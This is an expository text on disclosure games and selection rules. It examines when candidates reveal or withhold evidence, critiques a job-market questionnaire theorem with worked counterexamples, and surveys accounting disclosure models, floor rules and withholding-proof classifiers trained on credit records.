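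If every candidate has evidence, the selector already treats a blank as the lowest value in equilibrium, so a binding rule to do so leads to the same choice of candidate. The rule makes candidates' behavior more certain, because Clara only has to know that the selector will apply it rather than trust the selector to think the worst of a blank.

If only Clara discloses, the lowest-possible rule requires the selector to appoint her with her 30, even if it suspects that Anna and Boris are silent by accident and would average 50. If candidates doubt that the selector would follow the rule in this case, Clara must again guess how it will interpret silence.

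Binding rules can also protect silence. In the United States, the right to remain silent prevents judges and juries from drawing adverse inferences when a defendant refuses to provide information. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should be free to draw such inferences, because the best binding policy in their model leads to the same inferences as the equilibrium. But their model leaves out police pressure and false confessions, which are part of the case for the right.

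A selector who knows that every candidate has the evidence can use a simpler rule and reject anyone who withholds anything, as Krishnaswamy and colleagues mention in passing. This is equivalent to giving a blank a score below the lowest possible one, so the same proof applies. But the selector would find this rule even harder to stick to. If Anna, Boris and Clara all withhold their certificates, the selector must leave the post empty, although drawing lots would bring in someone who scores 50 on average. If blanks instead received the lowest possible score, the selector could draw lots.

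## Do independence and stochastic dominance make disclosure dominant?

A selector can make disclosure dominant by committing to count every blank as the lowest possible score. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues claim the same result for the milder lowest-discloser rule, which counts a blank as the lowest disclosed score. Their argument works if each candidate only has to meet a fixed threshold. It fails in some cases where candidates compete for limited places, because the candidate whose score fills the blank is then a rival.

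### One questionnaire for every department

Statistics departments get more applicants than they can interview and cannot easily tell who would accept an offer. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues propose a questionnaire to help departments choose whom to interview. Their example, the *Academic Job Market Preference Questionnaire*, has six questions, on town size, region, teaching hours, type of courses, the number of PhD students per faculty member and the importance of a nearby medical school.

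Each department compares the answers with its own characteristics and calculates an alignment score, which measures fit and runs from 1/2 to 1 in the simulations. A better fit makes a candidate more valuable to the department and also suggests that the candidate would accept an offer. The department ranks its applicants on the combination of value and likelihood of acceptance, and interviews those at the top.

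Departments cannot verify the answers, so an applicant who loves cities can claim to love small towns. But the same answers go to every department, so a lie that improves the fit with one tends to worsen it with others. Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain from lying, and this limit shrinks as more comparable candidates compete for each interview. The rest of the discussion assumes honest answers.

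They claim in Theorem 1 that sending the questionnaire to every department is best on average, whatever the other candidates do. A candidate's total payoff is the sum over departments of the job's value to the candidate times the chance of an offer. They assume that candidates have not seen their scores, that these scores are independent draws from one distribution, and that a candidate's scores at different departments are also independent of one another.

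### The argument, and where it works

Suppose alignment scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and nine of a candidate's rivals disclose. A candidate who also discloses gets one draw from this range, which averages 0.75. The department assigns a silent candidate the lowest of the nine disclosed scores, which averages 0.55. The single draw has an 80% chance of exceeding 0.6, compared with 13% for the lowest of nine. The same ordering holds at every other threshold, so the candidate's own score stochastically dominates the assigned one. Since a higher score never reduces the chance of an offer, Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues conclude that disclosing can only help on average.

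The conclusion follows if the department interviews everyone above a fixed bar. With a bar of 0.6, the candidate gets an interview 80% of the time by disclosing and 13% by staying silent. If only one rival discloses, the two chances are equal, because the lowest of a single draw is the draw itself.

In this case the independence that the theorem assumes, between scores and between departments, isn't necessary for the argument. The lowest of several scores is never higher than any one of them, so if all the scores have the same distribution, a candidate's own score stochastically dominates the lowest even when the scores are correlated. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a candidate can consider each department separately, as long as an offer from one doesn't depend on scores at another.

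### What stochastic dominance leaves out

When places are limited, a candidate's chance of selection depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. Stochastic dominance compares two quantities one threshold at a time and ignores any dependence between them. Belzunce and Martínez-Riquelme (2026), in *A new stochastic dominance criterion for dependent random variables with applications*, consider this the criterion's main drawback and propose a replacement for comparing investments whose returns rise and fall together.

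Kemal scores 60, 70 or 80 with equal probability, and Lena scores 61, 71 or 81 with equal probability, so Lena's score stochastically dominates Kemal's. But suppose their scores are dependent, with Lena scoring 61 whenever Kemal scores 70, 71 whenever he scores 80, and 81 whenever he scores 60. Kemal then scores higher two times out of three.

This cannot happen if the two scores are independent. Both *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) and *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) state that if two quantities are independent, the dominant one is at least as likely as not to be the larger. Theorem 1 assumes independence, but only between the candidates' true scores. The score that fills a blank is a copy of some rival's score, so it cannot be independent of the rivals' scores.

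### A candidate who should stay silent

Two candidates, Elena and Farid, want the one place at a department. The department ranks them by quality multiplied by alignment score and thinks each equally likely to accept. Elena's quality is 1 and Farid's is 0.9. Farid discloses, and neither knows their own score. (These calculations apply the rule and assumptions of Theorem 1 to a small case; they are not results from the paper.)

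If Elena stays silent, the department gives her the lowest disclosed score, which is Farid's score, s. Her total is s and his is 0.9s, so she wins with certainty.

If she discloses, she wins when her own score is above 0.9s. She is certain to win when s is below 0.556, because 0.9s is then below 0.5, her lowest possible score. For higher s, her chance is 2 − 1.8s, which is 65% when Farid has 0.75 and 20% when he has 1. Averaged over all his possible scores, her chance is 64.4%.

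So Elena gives up more than a third of her chances by disclosing. Comparing the scores by stochastic dominance would not show this loss, because her own score and the one she gets by staying silent have exactly the same distribution. The whole advantage of silence comes from copying Farid, since if the department had filled her blank with a random draw unconnected to his score, she would also have won with probability 0.644 by staying silent.

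Elena's average lead over Farid is 0.075 whether or not she discloses. Her lead can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.55 if she discloses, but it is always between 0.05 and 0.1 if she stays silent. A candidate who is already ahead prefers the small but certain lead, because disclosing could put her behind.

Farid's position is the reverse of Elena's. If she discloses, he wins with probability 0.356 by disclosing and never by staying silent, since he would then have the same score as her and a lower quality. If she stays silent, he cannot win, because the department always appoints her, whatever her fit. The department then gets 0.75 on average, compared with 0.797 if both disclosed and it appointed the candidate with the higher total.

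### More rivals than places

Disclosing becomes better again for Elena if Greta, who also has quality 0.9 and also discloses, joins the competition. If Elena stays silent, the department gives her the lower of the two rivals' scores, and she wins only if it is more than 90% of the higher one, which happens with probability 0.289. If she discloses, she wins with probability 0.500. With two places for the three of them, staying silent is better again, because a silent Elena always finishes ahead of whichever rival has the lower score and is therefore certain of a place.

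The table gives Elena's chance of a place when all her rivals have quality 0.9 and disclose.

| Places | Rivals | Elena discloses | Elena silent, lowest-discloser rule | Elena silent, lowest-possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.649 | 0.368 | 0.034 |

Staying silent is better in the two rows where the number of disclosing rivals equals the number of places. If more rivals disclose than there are places, disclosing is at least as good as silence on average, whatever the candidates' qualities. The proof uses the same assumptions and ranking method as Theorem 1.

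1. Rank the disclosing rivals and find the one who would take the last place. Elena needs a score high enough to beat this rival. Call it the cutoff.

2. Since there are more disclosing rivals than places, at least one of them ranks below that. Suppose it is Greta. Greta's missing out is bad news about her score, so a fresh draw from the original distribution dominates her score.

3. If Elena stays silent, her score is the lowest one disclosed, which is no higher than Greta's. If she discloses, her score is a fresh draw that has nothing to do with the cutoff. She is therefore at least as likely to beat the cutoff by disclosing.

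This still holds when some rivals stay silent. If Elena discloses, no silent rival of lower quality can overtake her, because the rule gives that rival a score no higher than hers. Disclosing might also move her above some silent rivals of higher quality, who are all sure to rank above her if she stays silent.

A single unsuccessful discloser is enough to remove the advantage of silence, even if that candidate had no chance of winning. Suppose Elena faces Farid and Henrik, who has quality 0.5 and discloses. Henrik's total cannot exceed 0.5, so he cannot win the place. But his score may now be the one used to fill Elena's blank, so her chance of winning if she stays silent falls from 1 to 0.644, the same as if she disclosed.

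The theorem therefore needs a condition on what the other candidates do. Under that condition, disclosure is a best reply to a large class of rivals' strategies, but it is no longer dominant. The condition is easy to meet in a busy market. Each simulated department interviews five people, and if 5% of 300 candidates disclose, 15 questionnaires are in circulation.

This condition is hardest to meet when the scheme is new. Suppose nobody has disclosed and the department ranks on quality alone. If Farid is the first to disclose, every silent candidate gets his score, so everyone's quality is multiplied by the same number and the ranking doesn't change. He gains nothing by disclosing, so everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium. Under the lowest-possible rule, a lone discloser does move up relative to everyone who stays silent.

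### Scores that move together

Unlike the fixed-bar argument, the proof with more rivals than places assumes that the rivals are independent. Suppose that Farid and Greta give identical answers to every question. The alignment score depends only on a candidate's answers and the department's characteristics, so the two have the same score at every department and in effect count as one rival. Each score still has the same distribution as Elena's. If she stays silent, she gets the same score as they do, beats both and wins the single place with certainty. If she discloses, she wins with probability 0.644.

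Weaker correlation is also likely, because every candidate's score depends on the same department. If the department is in a small town, all the candidates who asked for a big city will score badly. Candidates who don't yet know where the department is will regard their scores as correlated for this reason alone.

Correlation can also make the choice to disclose irrelevant. If Elena gave the same answers as Farid, her score would equal his and she would win, whether or not she disclosed.

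Independence plays a smaller role in the classical theory. Hagenbach and colleagues need independent types for some of their conditions for full disclosure, including one for cases where stronger candidates gain more than weaker ones by appearing stronger. They do not need independence when every candidate always wants to look as good as possible, as is usual in hiring.

### Candidates who expect to fit badly

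Theorem 1 also assumes that all candidates have the same prospects, even after they have filled in the questionnaire. But a candidate who has ticked "major metropolitan area" and is applying to a college in a small town has reason to think their prospects are worse than the others'.

Suppose Iris expects a score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, while her rivals' scores run from 0.5 to 1. The department interviews everyone above 0.6, so candidates don't compete for places. Iris gets an interview half the time if she discloses, but if she stays silent, her chance depends on how many rivals disclose.

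| Disclosing rivals | Iris discloses | Iris silent, lowest-discloser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% |

She should stay silent unless at least four rivals disclose. With a bar of 0.7, she should stay silent however many rivals disclose, because she can never clear the bar by disclosing and silence always gives her some chance. Against nine disclosing rivals, that chance is 1%. Stochastic dominance doesn't hold in this example, so the argument fails even for a fixed bar.

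### Candidates who know their scores

The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that candidates have not seen their scores. The example questionnaire makes that assumption hard to accept in full, because most of its questions concern facts an applicant can look up, such as the region, the size of the town and whether there is a medical school nearby. Applicants may not know how much weight a department gives each answer, but they can often tell a good fit from a bad one.

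A candidate that knows it has the lowest score among those disclosing does at least as well by withdrawing, because the next lowest score then fills its blank. Unraveling can therefore run in the opposite direction, from the bottom up. If Anna, Boris and Clara have scores of 80, 55 and 30 and all three disclose, Anna wins.

1. Clara withdraws. Her blank now counts as 55, Boris's score. Anna still wins, so Clara has gained nothing yet, but she has lost nothing either.

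2. Boris now has the lowest score on show. If he withdraws as well, both blanks count as 80, and all three candidates go into a lottery. His chance rises from zero to one in three, and so does Clara's.

3. Anna cannot stop them. She has proved her 80, and the rule has given the same 80 to everybody else. If she too withdraws, the rule has no score to assign.

The selector gets an average score of 55 instead of 80. The order matters because Boris would have gained nothing by withdrawing while Clara was still disclosing her 30.

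Dessein and colleagues describe the same reversal in college admissions. They consider a college that promises not to punish missing scores and so counts each one as the average of the scores submitted by similar applicants. The student with the lowest submitted score then does better to withhold it, which raises the average, and students keep withdrawing until nobody submits. Under the lowest-discloser rule, a candidate gains less by withdrawing, because they move up only to the next lowest score instead of the average. With 100 disclosing candidates and scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, neighbouring scores typically differ by about 0.005. Many candidates would not bother to withdraw for so little, so in a large market the process might never start.

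Choosing which departments receive the questionnaire can have a larger effect. Suppose that candidates send it only where they expect to score above 0.75. The lowest of nine such scores averages 0.775, and the department gives that lowest score to every silent applicant, including those whose true score is 0.5. Candidates then have a strong incentive to hide a bad fit because others are already hiding theirs.

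Under the lowest-discloser rule, Boris's withdrawal raises the value of Clara's blank from 55 to 80. The classical theory's skeptical reading of silence doesn't have this weakness. In the full-disclosure equilibria Hagenbach and colleagues characterise, others attribute a surprising silence to a single type, and that type does not depend on what anybody else has disclosed.

### Two ways to repair the rule

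The simplest fix is to fill every blank with 0.5, the lowest score on the scale. If Elena stays silent, she then beats Farid only if his total is below 0.5, so her probability of winning is 0.111, compared with 0.644 if she discloses. The general proof for the lowest-possible rule also covers all the other cases, including correlated scores, candidates who expect to fit badly and candidates who know their scores.

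In a large market this changes very little for silent candidates. If 270 rivals disclose and scores are evenly spread, the lowest disclosed score averages 0.502, so the two rules give almost the same number. They differ when few rivals disclose, and in that case the lowest-discloser rule is wrong.

The other repair keeps more of the original idea. The department could fill blanks with the lowest score disclosed in the previous year and announce that number in advance. If scores in different years are independent and have the same distribution, this number, like the candidate's own score, is independent of the current rivals' scores, so the argument from stochastic dominance works. For any given set of rivals' scores, a candidate who hasn't seen its own score is at least as likely to get a place by disclosing it as by leaving it blank. But candidates who know that their scores are below last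 year's lowest would still hide them, so this repair, unlike the first, depends on candidates not knowing their scores.

### The simulated job market

Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues tested the design on a simulation of the American market for new statisticians, with 103 departments and 300 new candidates a year. Each department has a 60% chance of hiring in a given year. A department that is hiring interviews five people, makes one offer, and works down its list if the candidate declines. They simulated ten years of hiring 200 times and varied the share of candidates who completed the questionnaire.

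The share of candidates who found a position rose from 8.0% without the questionnaire to 12.6% when everyone completed it. With about 62 openings a year for 300 candidates, no scheme could place more than about a fifth of the candidates. The share of openings left unfilled fell from 61.9% to 39.7%. Most of the improvement came from less prestigious departments, which no longer interviewed star candidates who would turn them down.

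Candidates who stayed out did very badly. When 90% took part, only 0.6% of the others found a position. With 30 non-participants a year, that is one job every five or six years. Even when only 5% took part, the average participant's payoff was more than 12 times a non-participant's.

Kaazempur-Mofrad and colleagues present these results as support for Theorem 1, but the simulation imposes the lowest-discloser rule and does not test strategic choice. It fixes in advance who completes the questionnaire, so no candidate can withdraw after looking up a department or working out that there are few rivals. It also places candidates in a large market, where a blank is worth very little and more rivals usually disclose than there are interviews. The results are good evidence that silence hurts candidates in such a market when departments apply the rule. They do not cover a department with two serious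 applicants, or candidates who send their answers only where they fit. The proposed pilot study, with real departments and applicants who choose for themselves, could show whether candidates actually behave this way.

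## What if some candidates have no evidence, or disclosure costs something?

The unraveling argument assumes that every candidate has evidence, that the selector knows this, and that showing it is free. Diana lost her certificate, so she has no evidence to show. If some candidates are in her position, a candidate who leaves the space blank may not be hiding anything, so Clara can leave out her 30 and hope the selector thinks she has no certificate either. If certificates cost money to send, a candidate may also stay silent to save the fee.

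### Hiding among people with nothing to show

Accounting researchers analyzed both cases while trying to explain why companies withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has a forecast, and a manager without one cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea into a model in which investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is hiding bad news, and managers disclose only part of what they know.

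The same model works for candidates. Write quality as a number from 0 to 1, evenly spread, so that Anna has 0.80 and Clara 0.30. Each candidate has a certificate with probability p, whatever their quality, and nobody can prove that they have none. Each wants the selector's estimate of them to be as high as possible. Let t be the value that the selector gives to a blank. Candidates with certificates then show them if their quality is above t, so blanks come from two groups:

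- candidates without a certificate, who make up a share 1 − p of the field and average ½;
- candidates hiding a certificate, who make up a share pt and average t/2.

In equilibrium, t must equal the average quality of everyone who sends a blank:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If r is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

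t = r / (1 + r).

The share of candidates who send blanks, (1 − p) + pt, also simplifies to r.

| Chance of having a certificate | Cutoff t | Candidates who send a blank | Of these, hiding a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

Anna and Boris show their certificates in every row. Clara hides hers if half of candidates have one, because a blank is then worth 41 points and her score is only 30. If 90% have one, she shows it. Even when only 1% of candidates have no certificate, another 9% have one and hide it.

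The cutoff is always below the average quality, because the silent group mixes average candidates with weak ones. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* for any continuous distribution over a range, and also proves that there is only one equilibrium. If there were two with different cutoffs, nobody would get a lower estimate under the higher cutoff, and everyone who stayed silent would get a higher one. But this is impossible, because the estimates must average out to the true mean in every equilibrium.

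Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change how many candidates disclose. If scores ran evenly from 60 to 100 and 90% of candidates had certificates, the cutoff would be 69.6, which is again 24% of the way up the range. Smith shows the same for the normal distribution and applies the result to empirical work: if everybody already knows that one group of companies is more profitable, this model gives no reason to expect that group to disclose more often.

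Candidates who hide a certificate may later reveal that they hid it. Jung and Kwon suggest that managers do this when they release figures only after investors have heard bad news elsewhere, to show that things are less bad than feared. Suppose half of candidates have certificates, and Clara hides hers, which shows a score of 30. The selector then learns that nobody at Clara's school scored above 50. With scores from 0 to 50, the selector would estimate Clara's at only about 21 if she sent nothing, so she now sends in her certificate. If she could not have obtained it in the meantime, the selector knows that she was hiding it.

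### When showing evidence costs money

In the other classic model, everyone has evidence but loses something by showing it. In Verrecchia's 1983 version, which he revisits in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), managers who want a high share price disclose favourable information and withhold the rest, even though investors know that withheld news is worse. Verrecchia finds this loss most convincing when disclosure gives away something valuable to others. A firm bidding for a contract faces such a loss if the best proof of its skill would reveal its methods to competitors.

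Suppose an employer pays workers according to their expected quality, and showing a certificate costs c in the same units. A worker exactly at the cutoff t must be indifferent between showing the certificate, which brings t − c, and staying silent, which brings the average quality of the silent. With quality evenly spread from 0 to 1, that average is t/2, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

For example, suppose the employer pays $100 for each expected point on the 100-point scale, and sending a certificate costs $1,000, the value of ten points. The cutoff is then 20 points, and silent workers earn $1,000. Clara earns $3,000 by showing her score of 30, which leaves her $2,000 after the fee. A worker with a score of 15 would keep only $500 after the fee, so that worker stays silent.

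| Fee | Cutoff | Pay for silence | Clara (30) | Boris (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | $1,000 | shows | shows |
| $2,000 | 40 | $2,000 | hides | shows |
| $4,000 | 80 | $4,000 | hides | hides |

At a fee of $5,000, even the best worker gains nothing by disclosing. Boris stays silent in the last row, which could not happen in the model with missing certificates, because there anyone above average who has evidence shows it. A good candidate may therefore disclose nothing if evidence is expensive.

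Smith points out that the fees are a pure loss to those who pay them. The average salary is $5,000 whether or not workers disclose, so a worker can gain by disclosing only at the expense of others. Before learning their scores, workers would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. A moderate fee wastes the most money. At $2,500, half of the workers pay, which costs $1,250 per worker on average, compared with $800 when the fee is $1,000. Disclosure is more valuable if the employer has to choose whom to hire, because the certificates then lead to a better choice.

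Which model fits depends on whether the selector knows that the candidate has evidence. Smith recommends the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and the no-evidence model where outsiders cannot tell, as with clinical trials whose results arrive at unknown times. Similarly, an employer knows that every graduate has a transcript, so a graduate who doesn't send one must be withholding it. But a college that accepts either of two entrance tests cannot tell whether an applicant who sends one result also took the other test.

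### One model for both

Verrecchia observed that doubt about whether information exists "works like a disclosure cost". Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, turn this into a single model. Each sender privately learns both a quality x and a cost c of disclosing it. If P is the value of a blank, the sender discloses when x − c is at least P. In equilibrium, P is the average quality of those who stay silent:

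P = the average of x among senders with x < P + c.

If every candidate has the same disclosure cost, the model is Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero with probability p and infinite otherwise, the model is that of Dye, Jung and Kwon, because a candidate with an infinite cost never discloses, just like one without a certificate.

The model also covers mixtures, such as when half of the candidates can show a certificate for free, 40% must pay the equivalent of ten points, and 10% have none. Solving the equation gives a blank a value of 24.7. The cutoff is 24.7 for those who can disclose for free and 34.7 for those who must pay, so Clara shows her 30 if it is free and hides it otherwise. The selector sees some certificates with scores below 34.7 while some better candidates stay silent.

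Companies often publish bad news, whereas each of the older models predicts that nobody discloses anything below a single cutoff. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that did or did not forecast their earnings. They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 4.04, in units of the standard deviation of earnings. The "cost" covers every motive other than the news, so it can be negative, meaning that disclosure itself benefits the company. A normal distribution with these values puts about a third of costs below zero. The news had only a modest effect. In their estimates, a company whose earnings later matched analysts' expectations had issued a forecast about 34% of the time, and one whose earnings beat them by a standard deviation had done so about 38% of the time. The estimates also assume that costs are unrelated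 to the news; without that assumption, the data are not enough to determine the costs.

Bertomeu and colleagues also find that, if the lowest possible quality is 0, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if x − c is never below 0, apart from cases with zero probability. Full disclosure is easiest to sustain when the selector treats a blank as quality 0, but even then candidates with x − c below 0 will stay silent.

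A fixed fee fails this test if quality can be as low as 0, because candidates whose quality is below the fee would lose by disclosing. Missing certificates also fail it, since lacking one is equivalent to facing an infinite fee. A fee that shrinks with quality can pass. Suppose an agency certifies workers and takes 10% of their pay. Every worker keeps something after the fee, so full disclosure is an equilibrium, and it is the only one if quality is evenly spread. If employers paid P to workers who disclosed nothing, everyone with quality below P/0.9 would stay silent, and their average quality would be about 0.56P, too low to justify paying P.

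If the agency takes 60%, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, because workers do better keeping 40% of their value than leaving a blank that counts as 0. But if nobody signs up, a blank is worth 50 points, and even a worker with 100 would keep only 40 by signing up, so universal silence is also an equilibrium. To choose between such equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues ask whether the candidates who would gain if silence were valued more highly could credibly propose that change. Here every worker would gain, so full disclosure fails the test. More generally, they prove that full disclosure never passes this test if an equilibrium with partial disclosure exists.

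They also show that candidates could restore full revelation by wasting money in public. Suppose candidates without certificates visibly spend an amount worth 50 points on something useless, and the selector values anyone who does so at 50 and anyone who neither spends nor shows a certificate at 0. A candidate with a certificate does better to show it, because spending 50 to be valued at 50 gains nothing. The selector then learns everything that can be learned, but candidates without certificates end up no better off than if the selector had valued them at 0.

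### What the lowest-possible rule does to Diana

A selector could instead commit to counting every blank as 0. If certificates are free to show, the proof that disclosure is dominant still holds for every candidate who has a certificate. The only blanks then come from candidates without one, and the selector treats them as the worst in the field although they average 50.

Suppose two candidates compete for one place and each has a certificate with probability 0.9. Diana, who has none, can win only if her rival also has none and she wins the draw, a 5% chance. A candidate with a certificate has a 55% chance, although the two groups are equally good on average. The rule also hurts the selector, because it ranks a candidate with a proven quality of 10 above Diana, whose expected quality is 50.

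A fee creates a different problem, because disclosure may not be worth the money. Even if a blank counts as 0, a worker with a quality of 5 won't pay 10 to prove it. When several candidates compete for one place, a better candidate may pay the fee and still lose to a stronger rival, so the best choice again depends on what the others do.

### A floor instead of a penalty

Ben-Porath and colleagues, whose dean has one job slot for several departments, find the best selection rule when some candidates may have no evidence. In the version that matches Dye's model, each candidate either has perfect proof of quality or has none, every candidate wants the place, and qualities are independent across candidates. The selector knows how likely each candidate is to have evidence, and uses the equation above to calculate a separate silence value for each. The rule then works as follows:

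1. Assess each candidate who proves a quality above their silence value at the proven quality.
2. Assess everyone else at their silence value, including candidates who prove a lower quality.
3. Give the place to the candidate with the highest assessment.

The selector assesses each candidate at the higher of their proven value and their silence value. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule, even one that uses lotteries, gives the selector a better result on average. If there are several identical places, the selector gives them to the candidates with the highest assessments.

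They also describe the rule in terms of a favourite. Suppose only half of the candidates from Diana's country have certificates, compared with 99% of those from Boris's and Clara's. Diana's silence value is then 41, while Boris's and Clara's are 9. Diana is therefore the favourite, and she gets the place unless someone else proves a score above 41. Clara's 30 is not enough, but Boris's 55 is, unless Diana can prove a higher score.

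Disclosure is dominant under this rule, as under the lowest-possible rule, because showing a certificate can raise a candidate's assessment but never lower it. This holds for any floor the selector fixes in advance, not only the silence value. A selector who misjudges how many candidates have certificates may choose the wrong person, but candidates still have no reason to hide their certificates.

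The floor affects the quality of the selection. The table shows the winner's average score when two candidates compete for one place and the selector breaks ties at random. If both candidates always had certificates, the average would be 66.7.

| Chance of having a certificate | Floor of 0 | Floor at the silence value | Floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.9 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
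| 0.99 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

A floor of 0 is equivalent to the lowest-possible rule. The best floor improves on it by less than three points in every row, but it makes a bigger difference to Diana. When 90% of candidates have certificates, her chance against a single rival rises from 5% to 16%. But in a field of ten, her chance is about three in a million even with the better floor, because some rival will almost certainly prove more than 24.

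### The same choice without a promise

The rule requires the selector to ignore bad news. If Diana shows a 10, the selector must still assess her at 41 and prefer her to Clara, who has proved a 30. A selector who had not promised to follow the rule would choose Clara, so Diana would hide her certificate. The selector would then still assess her at 41, and the place would go to the same person as under the promise.

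Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore predict that a selector in this situation would not give up anything for the power to commit. Under a binding rule, all candidates disclose whatever evidence they have, whereas without one, those below their silence value stay silent. Full disclosure is therefore dominant only if the selector promises not to use the low scores. Because this promise does not improve the choice of candidate, it would be worth making only if the selector wanted the low scores for something else, such as planning training.

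The floor rule also meets their stricter standard, robust incentive compatibility, which means disclosure remains a best choice even for a candidate who knows what the rivals will submit. The outcome therefore need not change if candidates disclose publicly and in turn instead of all at once. If Boris learns that Anna has already shown an 80, he still has nothing to gain by hiding his 55. Only the selector needs to know how likely candidates are to have certificates, to set the best floors.

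Similar calculations apply if candidates have no certificates but the selector can pay to test them. Suppose two candidates each have 20, 50 or 80 with equal probability, and a test costs the selector the equivalent of 15 points. The selector does best by naming one candidate as the favourite and appointing that person without a test unless the other claims to have 80. In that case the selector tests a candidate who claims 80 and appoints them if the claim is true. This gives the selector an average of 55 after costs, compared with 50 from appointing somebody untested and 53 from also testing claims of 50. This time the selector does need to be bound to the rule, because once the prospect of a test ensures that only candidates with 80 claim it, a selector who was free to choose would skip the test.

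### Training a selection rule on incomplete records

To use the floor rule, the selector must know how quality and evidence are distributed. An institution that decides on thousands of applications may have only past records with gaps. Krishnaswamy and colleagues designed methods for learning a rule from such records when some data are missing for innocent reasons, so the selector cannot simply reject incomplete applications.

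Krishnaswamy and colleagues use the two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, to illustrate the problem. Each score is high or low, and some applicants have taken only one test. The eight possible records are equally common. For each record, the table gives the share of applicants the college should accept.

| | ACT high | ACT low | ACT not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT high | 90% | 70% | 60% |
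| SAT low | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| SAT not taken | 60% | 20% | – |

If everyone reported honestly, the college would accept every record for which more than 50% of applicants deserve a place, and it would make the right decision 75% of the time. But those records include a high ACT with no SAT, so applicants with a high ACT and a low SAT would hide the SAT and get in, which reduces accuracy to 70%. The best rule that removes the incentive to hide accepts everyone with a high SAT and nobody else, and is right 72.5% of the time. It rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, though 60% of them deserve a place, because accepting them would also let in applicants who hide a low SAT.

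Their simplest method for larger problems modifies logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted items and converts the total into a probability.

1. Express every item as a number that is never negative, and count a blank as 0.
2. If a high value counts against the applicant, as debt does, reverse the item by subtracting it from a fixed maximum. Alternatively, split it into ranges and treat each range as a separate yes-or-no item.
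3. Give each item a weight, add up the weighted items and a constant, and convert the total into a probability. Accept the applicant if it is at least 50%.
4. Compare these predictions with the correct decisions in past cases, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the errors.
5. Reset any item's weight that has become negative to 0.
6. Repeat the last two steps until the predictions stop improving.

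Hiding an item can never help, because it replaces a contribution of zero or more with exactly zero. This applies the lowest-possible rule to each item, but the weights are trained on records with innocent gaps, so they account for those gaps. In the college example, the best rule puts all the weight on the SAT and none on the ACT.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer two other methods. When the distribution of applicants is known, one method finds the most accurate rule that never rewards withholding. The other, hill climbing, accepts an applicant who satisfies any of several simpler rules, each of which requires certain items. Every rule that gives no reason to withhold has this form. Hill climbing repeatedly retrains each simpler rule on the applicants whom all the others reject.

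In 2021 they tested these methods on the same four sets of credit records, with the same random gaps. The table compares the modified logistic regression with the ordinary version, which fills gaps with typical values. Both used all available items, with numerical ones split into ranges.

| Records | Ordinary, everyone reports fully | Ordinary, applicants withhold | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
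| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Under full reporting, the modified version scores 0.4 to 3 percentage points lower than the ordinary one, and withholding doesn't affect it. Results depend heavily on how the data are prepared. With only four items, not split into ranges, the modified method did no better than chance on the Taiwanese records (49.9%), while hill climbing reached 64.8%. The method that is optimal for a known distribution was right only about half the time when it used all the items without ranges, because few new applicants resembled anyone in the training data.

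These tests favour the methods in two ways. The deletions were random, so gaps gave no information about the applicant. In practice, gaps may cluster in certain groups, such as immigrants without a credit history. The methods also learn from records in which past applicants reported everything they had, and an institution that has long allowed people to withhold data may have no such records. Krishnaswamy and colleagues left that problem for later work. In a companion paper from the same year, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer extended the method for known distributions to decisions with more than two outcomes.

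Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt applicants with more missing data. They consider this partly unavoidable, because if a selector accepts someone who shows nothing, anyone can get in by hiding everything.

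## Does competition for a place make candidates reveal more?

If evidence is free to show and candidates' scores are independent, the number of rivals does not affect whether Boris reveals his score, because the selector's assessment of him depends only on what he shows. If 90% of candidates have certificates, the cutoff for showing one is 24 points whether there are two candidates or two hundred.

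The selector still gains from having more applicants, because they bring more certificates. In this example the appointed candidate averages 50 points with one applicant, 64.1 with two, 81.5 with five and 89.9 with ten. If everyone has a certificate, competition does not increase disclosure, since even a lone candidate reveals everything.

### A fee or a penalty

Suppose that everyone has a certificate and that showing it costs a tenth of what the single place is worth. The weakest candidate who pays the fee wins only if all the others are silent. If q is the share of candidates who stay silent and N is the size of the field, that happens with probability q^(N−1). By saving the fee, this candidate would instead join a lottery among N silent people. In equilibrium the two options are equally good:

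q^(N−1) × (1 − 1/N) = 0.1.

With two candidates, 20% stay silent. With five, 59% do, and with ten, 78% do. The fee is the same in each case, but a candidate is less likely to gain anything by paying it when there are more competitors.

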